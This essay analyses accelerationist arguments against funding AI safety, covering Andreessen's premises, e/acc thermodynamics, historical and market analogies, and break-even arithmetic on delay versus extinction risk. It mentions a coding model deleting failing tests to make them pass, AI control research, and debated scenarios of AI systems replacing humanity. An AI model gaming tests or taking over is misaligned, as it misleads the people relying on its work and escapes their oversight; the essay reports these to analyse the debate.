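# Accelerationist arguments against funding AI safety

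## What is AI safety funding, and what do its accelerationist critics claim?

AI safety is research and oversight meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether people misuse a system or lose control of it. Safety funding is the money, staff and computing power that companies, governments and donors devote to that work. Accelerationists believe AI development should go as fast as possible because speed does more good than harm, and many of them consider safety funding wasteful or even harmful. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022, made the view a slogan in the technology industry.

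Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* describes accelerationists as people who want AI to advance as quickly as possible, free of "overhyped safety concerns or government meddling". This description combines a wish for speed, a low estimate of the danger and a distrust of government. Someone can hold any one of these without the others, and they have different implications for safety funding.

### What the money pays for, and who pays

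An AI system's capabilities are what it can do, such as writing a working program from a one-paragraph description. Alignment means making the system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. If a programmer asks a coding model to make a program pass its failing tests and the model deletes the tests instead, it is capable but misaligned.

Alignment researchers look for ways to train such behaviour out of models and to detect it when it remains. In one branch, interpretability, they examine a model's internal calculations to find out why it produced a given output. In another, usually called control, they assume that a model's aims may be wrong and try to limit the damage, for instance by monitoring what it does and restricting what it can access. Safety funding also pays for testers who try to find out before a model's release whether it can, say, break into a company network. Other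 grants pay for safeguards against misuse, such as filters that block requests for help with a weapon, and for policy work, which includes drafting standards, advising legislators and sometimes campaigning for laws.

AI safety research covers a wider range of problems than the public argument suggests. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) screened nearly 2,800 academic papers and sorted the 383 they kept by the kind of risk addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system fail outside the conditions of its training. The next largest dealt with the difficulty of monitoring what a system is doing. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including whether an AI agent would let people correct it. Existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects (for example, an engineered pandemic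 that killed everyone), motivates only part of the field. The search ended in November 2023 and mostly left out the company research and online forums where much of the work on loss of control appears, so the proportions are a poor guide to spending in 2026, but the field is still broad. A person who regards extinction by AI as science fiction can still want research into why a medical model fails on unusual patients.

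Frontier companies, governments and donors fund AI safety work. Frontier companies, which train the most capable models of their time, provide salaries and computing power that their shareholders might prefer to see spent on capabilities. Governments spend taxes. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, runs AI Forge, a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to deliberate attack (DARPA, 2026). Donors give their own money, often through foundations such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen calls Coefficient Giving a major player and discloses that it funds his employer.

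Two ideas from economics explain why anyone outside the AI companies would pay for safety work. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who have no say in the activity causing it, such as factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing. Similarly, a company that releases a model able to help hackers puts some of the risk on strangers. A public good benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so markets supply too little of it. A lighthouse, for example, guides ships whose owners never contributed. A published method for detecting when a model is being deceptive would likewise help every developer, including those who spent nothing on finding it.

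### The argument in five premises

Accelerationists rarely lay out their case step by step, but readers can piece it together, mostly from two essays by Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies.

1. Faster AI is good. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, argues that human intelligence has improved almost everything people care about, that AI will multiply it, and that developing AI is therefore a "moral obligation".
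2. Delay is costly. If AI will find cures, people die while they wait for it. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and likens the deaths that AI could have prevented to murder. In the earlier essay he adds a political cost, that China may take the lead.
3. The danger is small or solves itself. Andreessen thinks it a "category error" to imagine AI deciding to kill people, since AI is code that people own and control, without the drives that evolution gave to animals. Other accelerationists rely on alignment by default, the claim that ordinary commercial development will produce aligned AI without a dedicated effort. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces this belief in e/acc to trust in markets: human extinction would be an enormous economic loss, so markets would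 steer away from it.
4. Companies and governments already handle what remains. Andreessen grants that AI will help criminals and terrorists. But hacking, theft and making bioweapons are already crimes, he replies, and defenders can use AI too. A version of this claim was in wide circulation in September 2026. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted the attacks on safety advocates into nine types, one of which was that existing liability law can do the job of regulation.
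5. Dedicated safety money does harm. It pays for alarm, alarm leads to rules, and established firms shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors, a process known as regulatory capture. Andreessen describes safety experts as "paid to be doomers". Matthew Petti, in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), argues that the movement is making AI more secretive and more concentrated, and would deprive the public of the technology it needs to defend itself.

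The conclusion is that nobody should fund AI safety.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

The decision about any particular sum is a comparison. Let *r* be the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe that the sum buys, *L* the size of the loss, *h* whatever harm the spending does, and *v* the good the same money would do elsewhere. The spending is worthwhile if

*r* × *L* > *h* + *v*.

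This inequality has no term for how good fast AI would be. It includes the harm from delay only if safety spending causes delay, in which case the lives lost belong in *h*. Accelerationist writing gets most of its moral force from the premises that fast AI is good and that delay is harmful, but these count against safety funding only if safety work slows AI down. An accelerationist who thought that safety research made AI easier to adopt would have a reason to fund more of it.

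Any of the remaining premises would be enough to defeat the case for funding if it were strong enough. Nobody can remove more danger than exists, so a low enough probability of catastrophe makes *r* × *L* negligible. But the larger the loss, the lower the probability has to be, and it is far from agreed that the probability is that low. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences. More than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. These are guesses, and no one has a track record of predicting such things, but an accelerationist who relies on a negligible probability still has to argue for it. Calling the question a category error does not do that, because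 a program can do damage in pursuit of a badly specified goal whether or not it is alive.

The premise that companies and governments already handle the danger differs from the others because it describes the total work on safety. A funder needs to know the marginal value of funding, which is the good done by the next dollar or hour, given what is already being spent. A second lifeguard at a quiet pool, for example, adds much less than the first. The next dollar would do little good only if existing work had already used up the good opportunities.

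Suppose, with invented figures, that a society would pay $100 trillion to avoid a particular catastrophe, and someone proposes a $1 billion safety programme. Ignoring side effects and other uses of the money, the programme breaks even if it cuts the probability of the catastrophe by one in 100,000. If nobody has yet done the obvious research, it might achieve one in 10,000, worth $10 billion. If companies have already done all the obvious research, the extra billion might achieve only one in a million, worth $100 million, and would be largely wasted even though the catastrophe remained quite possible. The redundancy premise therefore depends on what existing spenders leave undone, and it can be true even when the danger is high or false even when it is fairly low.

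The US government, which wants AI to advance quickly, has looked for such gaps and believes it has found some. DARPA presents AI Forge as complementing commercial work "rather than duplicating commercial efforts", with a focus on foundational research for national security. It also hopes to make this research attractive enough for frontier companies to take up, which implies that it thinks they do not yet invest enough in it. This is weak evidence about the programme's marginal value, because an agency has an interest in finding its own programme necessary. It does show that officials who favour acceleration are rightly considering whether public funding adds to what companies already do.

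A sceptic can ask the same question and get a lower answer. The undated blog post *Shouldn’t we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?* argues that a dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities, is highly unlikely within ten years. It would still fund research into the danger, at "no more than low millions to start with", and says the research should first ask whether the danger exists. It argues for waiting by comparing AGI to bombs that could destroy a city. People in the 1890s who somehow foresaw such bombs could have done almost nothing to prevent accidental detonations, because they did not know how the bombs would work, whereas engineers in the 1940s could do a great deal. Likewise, the post argues, if nobody knows how AGI will work, money spent later will buy far more safety. This is a serious point about research on hypothetical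 machines, but it has little force against studying models that hundreds of millions of people already use and that researchers can open up and examine today.

### Funding, regulation and slowdown

A research grant to a university team that studies how language models work is one example of AI safety funding. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, supported paying for such work because engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output, which makes the model hard to predict and hard to use where lives are at stake. The grant costs money but doesn't require any company to do anything, and if the team succeeds, hospitals and armies may adopt AI sooner.

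A law could require a licence to train such a model without funding any research. It would bind every developer, including those who think it foolish, and give officials the power to refuse a licence. The standard objections are that big companies will capture the licensing office and that start-ups and open-source projects will not survive the paperwork. Even if these objections are good, they don't apply to the grant.

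A slowdown is an outcome in which capabilities grow more slowly than they otherwise would. Licensing might cause one, but might not if officials approved every application within a week. A company can also hold back a model even if no law requires it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all endorsed developing ways of "pacing" AI, according to Johnston. Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities grow, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. A person could support pacing by voluntary agreement while opposing any licence.

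Accelerationists separate these positions when they discuss specifics. The Action Plan lists both removing "onerous regulation" and investing in interpretability, control and robustness as ways to accelerate innovation. Andreessen's manifesto includes "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the names of a campaign against technology. Yet in *Why AI Will Save the World*, he opposes any regulatory barrier to open-source AI and, in the same list of proposals, asks governments to work "vigorously" with the private sector on using AI for defence, including against cyberattacks and biological threats. This counts as safety work because it aims to prevent serious harm from misuse of AI.

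Much of the evidence offered for the claim that safety funding does harm is about regulation. Andreessen's main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an American banking reform that he says left the largest banks larger than before. Petti's article in Reason is mostly about a ban on uncontrolled research and the monopoly it would create. These examples count against safety funding only if the funding leads to such laws. That link is clear for grants to groups that lobby for licensing, but much weaker for grants to researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks. To object to the research grants, Petti has to rely on his separate claim that beliefs common in the safety movement have led companies to make odd design choices that make AI harder to control.

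### Two meanings of "by default"

People on both sides of this dispute say that something benefits humanity "by default", and they mean different things by it. (Alignment by default is a narrower claim, about how AI systems turn out.)

Some mean that AI developers and governments already serve humanity through their ordinary work, so nothing more is needed. In an argument for this view in the manifesto, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, writes that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value while the rest of society gets the other 98%, and concludes that innovation in a market is inherently philanthropic. The figure measures how the benefits are divided, not how much harm a technology does to third parties or what share of that harm its makers bear. It also gives a reason to doubt that companies will do enough on their own, because a company that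 could keep only 2% of the value of a safety discovery would have a weak motive to look for one.

Others mean that anything called safety work automatically does good. Few supporters of safety funding would say this outright, but defending a grant only because the stakes are high comes close to assuming it. *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?* offers a good counterexample, an imaginary request for $100,000 to study how the *Tao Te Ching* might reduce the risk from AGI. Precaution alone does not justify that grant, or a more respectable one, without some reason to think the project would work.

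Neither belief follows from the other, and refuting one does not establish the other. Companies may neglect safety even if much of what donors fund is useless, and outside research may help companies that already handle safety well to do better. The evidence on developers and governments is their incentives and conduct, while judging safety work requires looking at what particular projects have achieved and what they may have made worse.

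## Who are the accelerationists, and why do they think faster AI is good?

Accelerationism began as a theory of capitalism. Its best-known theorist, the British philosopher Nick Land, regards markets and technology as a single runaway process that people do not control, and he did not promise that speed would benefit anyone. *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (Land, 2017) explains this process through feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep a room's temperature steady, cutting the heating when the room gets too warm. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound climbs to a howl. Land thinks commerce and industry amplify each other in this way. In his view, the process has no purpose beyond its own growth, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

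Land traces the idea to the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who asked in 1972 whether revolutionaries should push the market further instead of withdrawing from it. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to build an anti-capitalist version, which Land dismisses because he defines capital as whatever speeds society up. He also argues that events now move faster than institutions can deliberate, so institutions will always act too late. If he is right, safety work is futile. But he offers no measurements to support this claim, and there are counterexamples. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, only thirteen years after chemists first warned about them.

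Effective accelerationism turned this bleak theory into a cheerful one. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its launch to a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published the founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, two months later. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a diyhpl.us transcript, Verdon recalls that the group bonded early on over mocking AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has funded much safety work.

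In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen lists Land, Beff Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints". He borrows Land's idea of the "techno-capital machine", in which technology and markets drive each other upward, but reverses Land's conclusion without giving an argument. He writes that the machine "serves us" and that people will always be the masters of technology.

Critics have concluded that effective accelerationism (e/acc) contains little philosophy. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) calls it a "rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism", and Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* calls it a thin veneer on Silicon Valley's usual impulses. They may be right about the motives, but e/acc's arguments could still be sound.

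### The thermodynamic argument

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argues from physics that matter receiving energy from outside tends to rearrange itself to capture more of that energy and release more of it as heat. Life arose this way. Evolution then favoured organisms that captured energy well, and intelligence made some of them better at it. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources in the same way. On this account, the universe favours bigger and smarter civilisations, and e/acc proposes to follow this "will of the universe" by hastening their arrival.

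The physics comes from Jeremy England, who called the tendency dissipative adaptation. It builds on a relation that G. E. Crooks published in 1999:

*P*(backward) / *P*(forward) = exp(−Δ*S*).

Here Δ*S* is the entropy that a process adds to its surroundings, which is proportional to the heat it gives off divided by the temperature. *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates the relation with billiards. Friction turns a rolling ball's motion into heat in the cloth. The ball could roll back by itself only if the atoms of the cloth returned that heat as one coordinated push, and the relation gives the tiny chance of this.

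Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, used a generalised form of the relation to compare two possible outcomes, A and B, for a system that an outside force keeps supplying with energy:

ln [*P*(A) / *P*(B)] = Δln Ω + Δln *R* + ΔΨ − ΔΦ.

Each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements make up an outcome. *R* is the probability of returning from the outcome to the start. Ψ is the average heat given off on the way, measured as entropy, and Φ corrects for fluctuations in that heat. If A and B have the same Ω and the same *R*, the one with the higher Ψ − Φ is more likely. Perunov and colleagues argue from this that driven matter tends towards states that it reaches by absorbing and dissipating energy with unusual reliability.

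Their conclusion depends on holding Ω and *R* equal, and e/acc drops that condition. Suppose, with invented figures, that A scores 5 higher than B on Ψ − Φ but 8 lower on ln *R*, with Ω the same. The total is −3, so A is about 20 times less likely than B even though it gives off more heat. Such offsets are hard to avoid, because Crooks's relation itself implies that, for a given forward probability, more heat means a smaller chance of reversal. Perunov and colleagues saw "two significant reasons to doubt" that an earlier form of their equation "could be at all useful": calculating *R* requires knowing the rate of every possible transition in the system, and extremely improbable paths dominate the averages. They avoided the second problem by counting only the likely paths, but their equation still includes *R*.

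Physicists have received the idea with interest and some caution. The review *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) presents it favourably as a way for systems to adapt without natural selection. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls it "still somewhat controversial", because nobody has clearly linked the equation to real physical systems. England himself warned in 2015, in a passage quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post, that the most likely result of such a process is sometimes "a pile of broken shards". The founding text's argument depends on something closer to a stronger principle, that systems maximise the rate at which they produce entropy. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) describes that principle as "still not well understood or widely accepted".

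The equation also may not apply to the universe as a whole, because it describes a system that exchanges energy with its surroundings, and as far as anyone knows the universe has none. Even if the universe did favour entropy, that would be a reason to expect black holes rather than life, because black holes can produce more of it. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* describes a civilisation that uses all the starlight in the Milky Way and diverts one small black hole to stop it merging with another. Stopping the merger would prevent more entropy than the civilisation could produce in many times the present age of the universe.

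Even if the physics were right, it would only describe what tends to happen, and concluding what people should do would also require a premise about value. High infant mortality was also a strong natural tendency, and nobody thinks doctors were wrong to resist it. In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic reports that e/acc supporters reply that fighting the universe is pointless. But if the outcome is certain, it doesn't need a movement to promote it, and if people can change it, they have to decide whether they want it.

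A better version of the argument rests on competition between societies rather than the will of the universe. Societies that command more energy and intelligence tend to outcompete those that command less, so anyone who wants their society to last should want it to grow. This argument is reasonable and derives no duty from physics. It also supports taking care, since a civilisation that wipes itself out can no longer capture energy. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* tries to remove one such worry by claiming that an advanced intelligence without consciousness would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage against a conscious one. England's equation has no term for consciousness, and the text gives no other evidence.

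### The argument from history

Most people who favour speed have never heard of dissipative adaptation. They think that people always fear new technology and that it usually turns out well. Andreessen makes this argument most fully in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on the website of his firm, a16z. He writes that every important new technology, from electric lighting to cars, radio and the Internet, set off a moral panic in which people convinced one another that it would destroy society. On this view, society survived and grew richer, and the alarm about AI deserves little weight because it fits the same pattern.

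Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. The history of such panics can therefore show only that public fear is a poor guide, not that a particular fear is wrong.

His evidence is strongest on jobs. People have predicted mass unemployment since the mechanical loom, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay line by line, grants much of this but objects to the claim that technology never destroys jobs. Jacobs argues that machines destroyed most loom-tending jobs and made possible others that may be less satisfying.

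The choice of cases matters more when the argument is about danger. Andreessen relies on the Pessimists Archive, a project that documents past panics about technology. A collection of panics tends to leave out warnings that proved right, such as those from public-health experts in the 1920s that lead in petrol would poison people, which it did for decades. It also omits harms that nobody feared in time, such as the damage that some chemicals did to the ozone layer. No archive could include a technology that destroyed civilisation, because nobody would be left to compile it.

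Even if no past technology has caused a global catastrophe, the risk from the next one still matters. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* trials without it. If 100 major technologies have been developed without causing a global catastrophe, the rule puts the chance for the next one at about 1%. The formula is crude and treats AI like any earlier technology, but 1% is far too high to call negligible when a catastrophe could destroy a civilisation.

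Many past technologies also turned out well partly because people paid to make them safe. Early electrical wiring started fires, and from the 1890s American insurers funded a laboratory to test electrical equipment. A critic of safety funding therefore can't infer from the history of electric lighting how the technology would have turned out without spending on safety.

Nuclear power is a stronger case for the accelerationists because fear of it prevailed. From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress* argues that opponents promised sensible guardrails but the American regulator imposed something close to a ban for 50 years. Andreessen recalls that President Nixon wanted 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000 and calls the failure to build them perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime. "Ban" is an exaggeration, since American utilities opened dozens of reactors in the 1970s and 1980s.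 Still, each plant that was never built meant that more coal was burned, and coal smoke kills people. An AI licensing office could do similar damage. But the lesson is about a regulator's power to refuse permission, since nobody blames research into safer reactors for the loss of nuclear power.

All these comparisons assume that AI resembles the earlier technologies. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) lists four features that make AI likely to transform society. Like steam and electricity, it can spread through almost every part of the economy. It replaces mental work, where earlier industrial machines mostly replaced muscle. It can make decisions and act on them without a person's involvement. And it may be able to improve itself, which no earlier technology could do. The last two matter most for safety, because earlier machines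 such as the loom had neither feature.

Andreessen would struggle to reject the distinction, because his case for AI depends on AI being exceptional. In the a16z essay he calls it quite possibly the most important thing civilisation has ever created, and "highly likely to be the control layer for everything in the world". If he is right, the record of radio and cars is an equally weak guide to AI's benefits and its dangers.

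### The market argument

Proponents of the market argument agree that AI needs direction, but think prices and competition supply it better than officials can. Andreessen takes this argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that knowledge of what people need, and of what it costs to provide, is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and that no central authority can collect it. Prices convey this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If chips become scarce, their price rises, and every firm that can manage with fewer has a reason to do so, whether or not it knows what caused the shortage. Competition then corrects mistakes, because a seller whose customers leave must change or close.

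*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* adds several objections to top-down control. It argues that officials see only part of a chaotic system and use models too simple to predict it, and that a corrupt official at the top can ruin everything below. It also objects that rules make everyone behave alike, and cites the biologist R. A. Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. If every company had to train its models the same way, nobody would discover a better way to train them.

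This argument is strong for most decisions about AI. No ministry could have listed in advance what people would do with language models, and no committee should decide how to divide chips between drug discovery and video games. But Fisher's theorem concerns reproductive success. Its counterpart in a market is whatever makes a product spread, and addictive or fraudulent products can spread very well. Variety helps a system adapt to the pressures on it, but those pressures may have little to do with human welfare.

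Prices also leave out externalities unless a court or a law puts them in. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted rules on poisonous substances and recognised that the owner of a smoky factory does not bear all the damage. And correction through failure works only when the failure is small enough for someone to learn from it and try again.

O'Neill and colleagues accuse effective accelerationists of wanting to manage 21st-century technology with an 18th-century economic system. They propose an economy that gives up growth as its goal. Few accelerationists would accept that remedy, but the problem they raise, unpriced harm, does not depend on it.

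Hayek's argument gives even less reason to oppose safety funding. He argued against central planning, and a donor who pays for a research project is not planning an economy. If knowledge about AI's dangers is also scattered among many people, his reasoning favours having many independent funders back different ideas. Andreessen himself says that markets create the wealth to pay for basic research and national defence, and some safety research is basic research.

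Andreessen does not leave AI's direction entirely to prices either. The plan at the end of his 2023 essay would deny start-ups any government assistance, but it calls for the "full power" of American business, science and government to make Western AI dominant. Jacobs notices the tension and asks who would build the defences Andreessen wants, if not the governments whose interference he rejects.

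### Where accelerationists disagree

By late 2026, supporters of faster AI disagreed about safety, and many had never used the e/acc label. The founders of e/acc and their early followers are mostly libertarians. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a self-described radical libertarian reports looking for reasons not to adopt the label and finding none. The investor Joe Lonsdale says that Verdon started the movement as a counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements". These libertarians freely mock safety researchers, but their founding text argues against regulation and central control and makes no case against laboratories that study how to make models reliable. In a 2026 article in Reason, Petti goes further and accuses the safety movement of making AI itself more dangerous.

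Investors share most of these opinions and have much more influence. The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* describes Andreessen as an official White House adviser. On 1 January 2026 his firm reissued Horowitz and Andreessen's 2023 podcast episode, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, so it evidently still stands by the manifesto. The manifesto is hostile to more than regulation, but none of the proposals in Andreessen's 2023 plan would cut research. He opposes regulation and despises much of the safety profession, but that doesn't mean he opposes every safety grant.

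Some people favour speed because they expect AI to produce enormous growth. O'Neill and colleagues found forecasts that range from marginal effects on the world economy to "explosive" growth, in which AI replaces human labour and speeds up the discovery of new ideas. Most economists are near the low end because they do not expect AI that can do everything people can. Someone who forecasts explosive growth is not necessarily an accelerationist, and O'Neill and colleagues fear that such growth would wreck the environment. A high forecast may even strengthen the case for safety funding, because people who expect more growth from AI would lose more in a catastrophe and should spend more to prevent one.

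A defender of speed can reply that such distant gains and losses are unknowable. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* makes this case against longtermists, who give great weight to the far future. The post argues that if economists struggle to forecast a policy's effects over twenty or thirty years, nobody can claim to know them over billions, so policy should rest on near-term results. This is a fair objection to arguments about the distant future, but it doesn't apply to the danger of an attack or an accident in the next few years.

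Nationalists want the United States to stay ahead of China, and many of them take the danger of AI seriously. A commenter on *Winning the power to lose* (KatjaGrace, 2025) observes that some accelerationists accept that AI is risky but race anyway, because they expect a worse future if an adversary builds it first. Because an army needs weapons it can predict, nationalists have a reason to support safety research, and they have the clearest record of doing so, as the White House's Action Plan and DARPA's programme show.

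People use the label loosely. In the same discussion, a commenter in 2025 counted Sam Altman of OpenAI among the "accelerationists", as someone outside e/acc who opposed AI regulation. By September 2026, Altman was endorsing ways of pacing AI. A list of accelerationists can therefore go out of date within a year or so, and a person's position on one law is a poor guide to their position on research.

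A smaller group would accept AI replacing humanity. *The no-human future* (2026), an essay on Land, distinguishes his vision from that of the "tech bros" who borrow his vocabulary. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and predicts that intelligence will leave it behind to reach the stars. One commenter on KatjaGrace's post thinks that the universe's natural fate is to fill with intelligence and that trying to prevent this would be immoral. In the same discussion, Matthew Barnett, who places himself on the accelerationist side, holds a milder view. He wants people alive today to live and thrive, but he does not favour humans over AIs in the distant future.

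People who hold the stronger view object to safety research on principle. They reject the goal of alignment because they do not think human aims should bind a greater intelligence, so no evidence about the quality of the research would change their minds. But they still have a reason to care which AI inherits the future. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Barnett under KatjaGrace's post, argues that even someone who values AI preferences for their own sake should value some AI futures far more than others, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Most people would consider an AI that filled the galaxy with paperclips a poor heir, and avoiding that outcome would require some ability to shape what AI systems want.

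## Does delaying AI cost more lives than it saves?

Most accelerationists care more about people who are alive now than about what will inherit the galaxy. Their most serious argument concerns opportunity cost, the value of what one gives up by making a choice. About 173,000 people die every day, according to the United Nations projections in StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2025). If advanced AI would cure disease and slow ageing, many people who die during a delay would otherwise have lived, perhaps for a very long time. Andreessen likens such deaths to murder for this reason.

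The argument is right that waiting does harm, and people who compare a risky AI with a safe present are mistaken, because the present is not safe. But a delay can save lives if developers use it to make a catastrophe less likely. Working out which effect is larger is partly a matter of arithmetic.

### The break-even calculation

Suppose advanced AI would prevent *D* deaths a year among *N* people, but might also kill everyone. A year's delay then costs *D* lives. If the extra year of work lowers the probability of catastrophe by Δ*p*, the delay also saves Δ*p* × *N* lives on average. It pays for itself if

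Δ*p* > *D* / *N*.

*All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED based on United Nations projections, gives a world population of 8.3 billion and a death rate of 7.7 per 1,000, which works out to about 64 million deaths a year. If AI would prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.77 percentage points, or 1 in 130, to save as many lives in expectation as it loses. If AI would prevent one death in ten, the threshold would be 0.077 points, or 1 in 1,300.

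The threshold also depends on when the cures would arrive, though less than one might expect. If cures come ten years after the AI that finds them, delaying the AI by a year still delays each cure by a year. But a long lag lowers *D*, because it gives ordinary medicine time to find some of the cures without the AI. People who care less about distant events will also give the later deaths less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, deaths 20 years from now count for 55% as much as deaths today, so the threshold falls from 0.77 points to about 0.43.

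A lag of a decade or more between capable AI and better medicine is plausible. In a comment on Matthew Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Charlie Guthmann recalls that approval of a new drug takes at least seven years. He reckons that a sufficiently capable AI in 2030 would not much change the drugs people take until the early 2040s. Barnett points out that more medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they needed other industries, such as plants for liquefying helium. He uses the example to argue that general-purpose AI will do more for health than specialised medical AI, but it also suggests that cures will have to wait for laboratories and factories. It is also unclear how soon a sufficiently capable AI will exist. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated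 that AI's help with AI research was not yet strong enough to make progress accelerate by itself, though it was getting stronger.

Counting years of life instead of lives can lower the threshold further. Most people who die are old. If AI cured their diseases but did not slow ageing, each might gain, say, ten years, while the average person would lose about 40 years to extinction. The threshold would then be a quarter as high, about 0.19 points. It returns to 0.77 only if AI stops ageing, because an 80-year-old whose life is saved would then have as many years ahead as anyone else.

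The size of the risk matters most. AI cannot save the sick if it kills everyone, so the expected number of deaths from delay falls as the risk *p* grows, and the threshold becomes roughly (1 − *p*) × *D*/*N*. A higher risk also means there is more risk for safety work to remove. If AI would prevent every death, the threshold for a one-year delay is as follows:

| Chance of extinction if AI launches now | Reduction that justifies a year's delay | Share of the risk |
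|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.77 points | more than all of it |
| 1% | 0.76 points | 76% |
| 10% | 0.69 points | 7% |
| 50% | 0.39 points | 0.8% |

Someone who puts the risk at half a percent and expects AI to abolish death should oppose even one year of delay. Someone who puts it at 10% should accept a year that removes a fourteenth of the risk. The two can agree on every moral question and still disagree about delay. Each further year also needs its own justification, and later years will probably achieve less if researchers solve the easier problems first, so an argument that justifies waiting one year may not justify waiting ten.

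### Counting future generations

The calculation so far counts only people alive now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counted everyone who might ever live. He supposed that the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes ours, could support about 10²³ people. On that assumption, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

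Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than avoiding delay, because a delay loses a small part of the future and extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years and every year in it is equally valuable, a year's delay loses a billionth of the total value, while each percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth of it in expectation. Cutting the risk by one point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years. On this view, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

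Barnett, who co-founded an AI start-up, replies that this reasoning applies to asteroids but not to AI. An asteroid could leave Earth with nobody to settle the stars, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive, and might build their own civilisation and spread across the universe. He agrees that this would be a terrible disaster for the eight billion people killed. But he thinks AI would replace humanity rather than leave the universe empty, so the deaths should be weighed against the billions of people whom AI might save or enrich. He adds that an AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity would also be powerful enough to transform medicine.

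If he is right, the decision depends again on *D*/*N*. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, and reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one. The break-even calculation gives the same answer in both cases. But he exaggerates the death toll of the ten-year delay when he says that nearly a billion people who might have been saved would die. At present death rates, the figure is about 640 million, even if AI could prevent every death from its first day.

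One commenter on the post, Denkenberger, objects that the long-run stakes of AIs replacing humans are small only if a universe run by AIs would be worth almost exactly as much as one run by people. If it were even slightly better or worse, the difference over billions of years would outweigh anything that happens to people alive today. Barnett answers that preventing a takeover now might only delay humans' loss of control by a few centuries, which is brief by astronomical standards. Denkenberger replies that even a tiny chance of keeping control permanently makes the stakes enormous.

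Denkenberger's arithmetic is correct, but it won't persuade someone who distrusts tiny probabilities multiplied by huge numbers. The answer depends entirely on a guess at the chance that humans keep control for a billion years. Toby Tremlett's objection in the same discussion is less speculative. People might use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before AI systems could look after themselves. The power stations would then fail, and neither humans nor AIs would be left. Tremlett concedes that such a weapon would be unlikely to kill everyone, so his objection defends Bostrom's argument for only a small part of the danger from AI.

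Barnett's claim that great danger implies great benefit is also weaker than it seems. Another commenter notes that curing ageing is a narrow goal, whereas destroying humanity could be a side effect of almost any sufficiently ambitious goal. A more powerful AI can do more good or more harm, and which it does depends on its alignment.

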